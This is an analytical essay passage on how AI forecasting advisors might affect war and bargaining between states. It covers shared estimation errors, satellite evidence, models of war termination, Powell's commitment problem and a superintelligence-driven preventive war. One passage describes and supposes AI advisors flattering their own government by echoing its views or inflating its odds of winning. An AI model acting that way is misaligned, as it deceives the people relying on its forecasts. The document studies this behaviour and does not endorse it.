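AI progress has repeatedly surprised forecasters, including those in the 2022 tournament. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. As one example, Alexander cites their forecast in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

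Rival advisors could share a mistake like this. Suppose both put A's chance of winning at 0.6 because they have underestimated B's new AI-controlled drones, and the true figure is 0.3. If war would cost each side 0.1, the two sides can settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7. If they had known the true figure, the range would have been 0.2 to 0.4. A gets more than its real strength would have earned, but the sides still avoid war, because bargaining depends on how far apart their estimates are and a shared error does not widen that gap.

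The peace lasts only while both sides share the error. B builds and tests the drones, so it will probably discover first how good they are. B's estimate of A's chance of winning then drops to 0.3, and B will concede at most 0.4, while A still demands at least 0.5. No deal is possible until A learns the truth too. If A had learned it first, this danger would not have arisen, because A would have accepted less. A shared mistake is therefore most dangerous when the underrated side is the first to correct it. This is likely when the mistake is about new technology, because the side that owns a weapon usually knows most about it.

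Some errors can cause a war even when both sides share them. Suppose both advisors wrongly think that whichever side strikes first has a 0.7 chance of winning. They agree about what would happen if A attacked and if B attacked. Each government can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from striking first, and no division gives both of them 0.6.

The advisors may also share a flaw and still make different forecasts. Astral Codex Ten describes AI models that, at worst, work out a user's opinion and repeat it back. Suppose two copies of one model each raised their own government's chance of winning by 0.1 to please it. In an even contest, one copy would put A's chance of winning at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. If the combined costs of war were 0.2, this gap of 0.2 would eliminate the bargaining range.

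Even the wording of the question could have this effect. Spiro found that GPT-4o overestimated the chance of a "yes" answer by 0.118 on average. If it had the same bias about an evenly matched war, and each government asked "Will we win?", each would get an answer of 0.62. A would put its own chance at 0.62 and B would put A's at 0.38, a gap of 0.24 even though both asked the same model. The bias may not carry over to this question, because many forecasting questions ask whether something unusual will happen, and the answer is usually no.

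Guey and colleagues deal with a similar problem by giving a model each statement and its reverse. A government could likewise ask "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" in separate conversations. If both answers were 0.62, they could not both be right, and averaging 0.62 with 1 − 0.62 would give an estimate of 0.5. This would not remove flattery, because an advisor that had information identifying the government it served could favour that side however the staff worded the question. To prevent that, the staff would also have to hide which side they were on, which would be difficult if the advisor had been given all of one side's secrets.

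## How much war rests on disagreement about power

If the advisors avoid these errors and agree on who would win, and both governments know they agree, that should prevent wars that would otherwise begin because the two sides' estimates were too far apart. Nobody has measured what share of wars begin this way, and nobody could run an experiment that gives rival governments the same estimate to see whether they fight. The evidence is indirect, and comes from what happened when armies became easier to see and from how wars end.

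### Watching from space

Reconnaissance satellites gave some governments much better information about their rivals' forces. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared records of which countries had these satellites with records of militarized disputes from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries able to spy from space were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after accounting for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

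Early and Gartzke attribute this partly to the openness of satellite spying. A government that discovers a spy or a cyber intrusion can usually shut it out, but it can't easily hide an armoured division from a satellite, even when everyone knows the satellite is there. Each side therefore knows what the other can see. They argue that a military advantage that is obvious to everyone and hard to undo usually leads to concessions, whereas a secret advantage tempts its owner to attack.

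However, most early satellite owners were rich and powerful, and several had nuclear weapons, which also discourage attacks. Statistical controls may not fully separate these influences from the effect of satellites. The finding also covers only attacks on countries with satellites, not attacks by them.

If satellites do prevent attacks, they may do it by making surprise harder, which is Early and Gartzke's main explanation, rather than by bringing estimates of power together. A government that can't surprise its rival has less to gain by striking first, and a rival that doesn't expect a surprise attack has less reason to strike preemptively. Both effects could keep the peace even between governments that had always agreed about who would win.

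Early and Gartzke discussed a test case in Good Authority during the Russian build-up around Ukraine, before the invasion of February 2022. Everyone could see the troops, and Russia did not deny their presence. Without surprise, Russia would need a very large and expensive invasion, which Early and Gartzke thought could make Putin hesitate. Russia invaded anyway, but a single invasion does not refute a statistical tendency. They had also warned that satellites reveal what an army is doing but not why. Nor could satellites show how well either army would fight, which the American forecast of Kyiv's fall got wrong.

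### Whether wars end when estimates meet

If wars begin because two sides disagree about their strength, they should end once fighting has brought their estimates together. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, derives this from a model in which two states bargain while they fight. They take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle that moves one side a step closer to total victory. One state knows the odds in each battle, while the other knows only that its own chance of winning could be low, medium or high.

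When both states know the odds, they settle without fighting. If one state doesn't know them, it learns from the battles and from its opponent's offers and refusals, and the two usually settle before either has won outright. They only need to agree on how likely each outcome is, so a war can stop while the side that is behind still has a good chance of winning.

In Slantchev's model, a government learns more from how its opponent negotiates than from the battlefield, even though negotiating behavior is easier to fake. If that is true of real wars, advisors that could determine beforehand who would win would give governments only part of what they now learn by going to war.

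The result depends on the timing of offers. In the model, a state that refuses an offer has to fight a battle before it can make a counteroffer, which gives both sides a reason to settle early. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011), Catherine and Jean-Pierre Langlois let both sides make or accept offers at any moment. The rivals then held to extreme demands instead of conceding gradually, and fought on until much of the war was over, each hoping the other would give in. They became less uncertain about each other throughout, but did not use what they had learned to narrow their differences.

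Advisors able to exchange offers within seconds would be closer to this second model. However, the Langlois model leaves out uncertainty about military capabilities, so it doesn't show that rivals would keep fighting after settling a disagreement about power. Early fighting may also mislead rivals. Fey (2015) proves in *Learning to Fight* that observing a limited number of noisy signals about relative strength can leave the risk of war higher than observing none, although enough signals eventually reduce it.

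The political scientist Alex Weisiger assembled data on when each country suffered its battle deaths in every interstate war on the Correlates of War list. Based on a statistical analysis of these data, he argues in *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016) that settlement becomes more likely after more extensive fighting, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have been getting worse. Short bursts of intense fighting do not have this effect. New leaders with no political ties to the leader who began the war are more likely to take power when it is going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies. Some governments may therefore not act on bad news until they have a new leader, and might ignore the same news from an advisor.

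Heavy fighting also exhausts both sides, so a settlement after a long war doesn't prove that either side has changed its estimate. The result for short bursts is some evidence that exhaustion isn't the whole explanation, since bursts cause losses too. But total losses and total information grow together, so their effects are hard to separate.

*What Determines the Duration of War?* tries to tell whether states at war compare their strengths or each fight until they reach their own limit, using a method biologists use to study animal fights. If two animals compare strengths, a stronger winner should convince the loser to give up sooner. If each continues to its own limit, a stronger winner gives no reason to expect a shorter fight. Wars between states last longer when the winner is more powerful and also when the loser is. This fits a contest of endurance better than one in which the sides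 compare capabilities. However, the test is reliable only if its measure of power is, and powerful states may fight longer wars because they have more at stake and more allies.

Data on individual battles might show whether governments learn about power or about resolve from fighting. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, points out that the two kinds of learning should produce different patterns in when wars end. If battles reveal who would win a long war, the chance that a war ends should keep rising as evidence accumulates. If they mainly expose countries that were bluffing, it should rise at first and then fall, because the bluffers drop out and the remaining opponents would have fought even with full information.

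Ramsay's results fit many of the usual claims about how battles end wars, but the data have serious gaps. The US Army's list of battles, the only large source, mostly covers wars involving Western powers and Israel. It leaves out naval battles, including Tsushima in 1905, where Japan destroyed a Russian fleet. It records one battle for the war between Russia and Finland but more than twenty for Okinawa. When another scholar checked eight battles from the full list, which goes back to 1600, the entries matched the historical record poorly. Ramsay used only twentieth-century battles, for which the records are better.

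### Wars that continue after both sides have learned

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information, which can cause disagreement about power, is a poor explanation for the longest wars. The 78 wars between states fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, with 13 lasting at least three years and six at least five. Civil wars are much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. If they still fight, something other than private information must be preventing a settlement.

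Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, reaches a similar conclusion from nine case studies and statistics on two centuries of wars. When leaders go to war expecting an easy victory, they usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. The most destructive wars tend to begin because one side fears the other's future power or does not trust it to keep any agreement. If so, advisors that agreed about power would prevent mostly the shorter, less deadly wars.

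Powell's other objection is that some wars become more likely as uncertainty falls. In the usual models of private information, a government that knows exactly what its opponent would accept will concede it, however much that is, because it would rather concede than fight. Britain in the 1930s does not fit these models. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly sure that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote about Hitler's wish to annex land in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

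One could reply that Germany was the poorly informed side, since Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. Powell accepts that this fits the events of 1939. But it explains Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 much less well, because Britain was already fighting by then.

Private information may also last longer than Powell suggests. Governments at war develop new weapons, train new reserves and make secret agreements with allies, so they acquire new secrets as the enemy discovers the old ones. Each side may also remain unsure of the other's resolve.

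The rival explanation, the commitment problem, is also incomplete. Blainey held that a theory of why wars begin should also explain why they end, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of the commitment problem did not show how fighting resolves it. A side that fights because it cannot trust the other's promises needs some reason to trust them when the war stops. Conquest would remove the problem, but most wars end with both sides still able to fight.

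### Agreeing on everything and still fighting

A numerical example shows how a commitment problem can cause a war between two governments that agree about everything. A and B are disputing a province that yields 1 unit of revenue per period. Each values revenue in the next period at 0.9 of the same revenue now, so the whole stream is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

War costs each side 1, and the winner keeps all the revenue. B has a 0.5 chance of winning if they fight now. From the next period on, its chance will be only 0.2 because A's economy is growing faster. Both advisors know all these figures, and each knows that the other does.

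| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| War next period | 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 | 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 |

An equal split kept forever would be worth 5 to each side, which is better than fighting now. But A won't keep to it, because in the next period A could get 7 by fighting. A will then demand new terms, and B will be too weak to refuse.

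A can offer B all of the current period's revenue, which is worth 1. After that, B can count only on what its weaker position will bring. If A then offers the least that B would accept instead of fighting, B's total is

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

B gets 4 by fighting now, so it attacks. It would attack even if A were more generous, because the most B could get in the next period without giving A a reason to fight is 10 − 7 = 3, which would bring B's total to only 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The two sides go to war even though they know it will destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over.

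Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when one side's power grows by more in a single period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. A could get 4 by fighting now or 7 by fighting next period, and the 7 is worth 6.3 today. The increase of 2.3 is more than the 2 that war would waste.

The speed of the change therefore matters as well as its size. If B's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.3 and then 0.2 over three periods, peace would be possible. B could take all the revenue for three periods and 0.18 of it in each later period. This deal would be worth just over 4 to B at the start, and neither side would do better by fighting at any point.

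According to Powell, the same mechanism explains some wars that seem to have other causes. When striking first brings a large advantage, a government that waits immediately loses power to its rival. Giving up territory can also shift power. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it lost the fortifications there and was less able to resist the next demand. Powell also treats a dispute over something that can't be divided as a commitment problem, because the two sides could settle it by lottery if each trusted the other to accept losing.

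Powell describes a separate cause of war, the cost of deterrence. Suppose A and B are permanently equal and share the revenue equally, but each has to spend 0.2 per period on its army to keep the other from attacking. That spending is worth 2 in total, which leaves each with 3. War is worth 4 to each if victory would end the need for an army, so both might prefer to fight. They could save the money by disarming together, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

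Better forecasting does not solve these problems and can make them worse. If B had not foreseen its decline, it would have expected to keep an even chance of winning and accepted any lasting share of at least 0.4, so there would have been no war in the first period. An advisor that correctly predicts the decline gives B a reason to attack before its chances of winning fall. Moltke's warning in the spring of 1914 about Germany's prospects was a forecast of this kind.

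Forecasts could also avert preventive wars. A government may fear a decline that is not coming, and an advisor it trusted could correct that fear. When the decline is real, two advisors that agreed on its size could work out how much the rising state would have to slow its growth, or what else it could give the declining state, to make a settlement possible. The rising state would still have to carry out the plan once it no longer needed the declining state's agreement.

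### When one side is about to build superintelligence

The commitment problem might be especially severe shortly before one state builds a superintelligence that its rivals lack. That state might invent new weapons, outgrow the world's other economies, or find ways to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces, and so gain an advantage too large for any coalition to resist. It could promise beforehand to leave other countries alone and share its wealth with them. But states usually keep treaties partly because others can punish violations, and no one could punish a state with that much power.

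Much information would also be private, because an AI system's capabilities are hard to see from outside and companies may keep their best models to themselves. Commitment is arguably the larger problem, because information is easier to obtain. Spies inside the leading project could discover how advanced it was, but they couldn't make its government keep a promise, and their findings might convince their own government that it had to attack soon.

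The province example gives a rough idea of how large the danger would need to be. Suppose B has an even chance of winning now, and thinks there is a probability r that A's superintelligence will reduce that chance to zero in the next period. Otherwise the odds stay even. If A later leaves B as much as it can without preferring war, B's best peaceful return is

1 + 0.9 × [r × 1 + (1 − r) × 6] = 6.4 − 4.5r.

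This falls below 4, the value of fighting now, when r is above about 53 per cent. If B expects A to take as much as it can get, B attacks when r is above one in six.

These figures are for a war that does fairly little damage to either side. If the damage to each side were 5, half the value of the whole prize, B would expect to gain nothing from a war it had an even chance of winning. It would have no reason to attack unless it feared losing more than the prize, such as its independence. War between nuclear powers could do far more damage than that. Fear that superintelligence would make nuclear forces useless may be a reason to act early, but those forces would still work on the day of the attack.

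An attack would also make sense only if it stopped the project. If a government bombed its rival's data centres but copies of the model existed elsewhere, it would face both a war and the decline it had tried to prevent. Power might also shift slowly enough for the two sides to adjust their terms as it did, if several states were a few months apart or if new weapons took years to build after the software was ready.

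The two causes of war are also hard to rank because they depend on each other. B's decision depends on r, and A knows more about r than B does. A's engineers might know that their new model was disappointing while B's advisor thought it was nearly finished. B would then attack because of a power shift that was not coming, and the war could have been avoided if A had been able to prove the truth. If the project was going well, proving it would make an attack more likely. Openness would reduce the risk of war in some cases and raise it in others, and there are no past examples from which to estimate how often each would happen.

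AI might also make promises more reliable. Much better lie detection could show whether a leader intended to keep a treaty, although the leader might later change course or lose office. A state could also build a superintelligence that refuses to help it dominate other countries. Its rivals would need to check that the system would refuse, and that the state could not retrain it or secretly build another that would help.

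Neither side would have such an advantage while their advisors remained equally capable. But each government would still have to ask its advisor whether the other side was about to build a better one.
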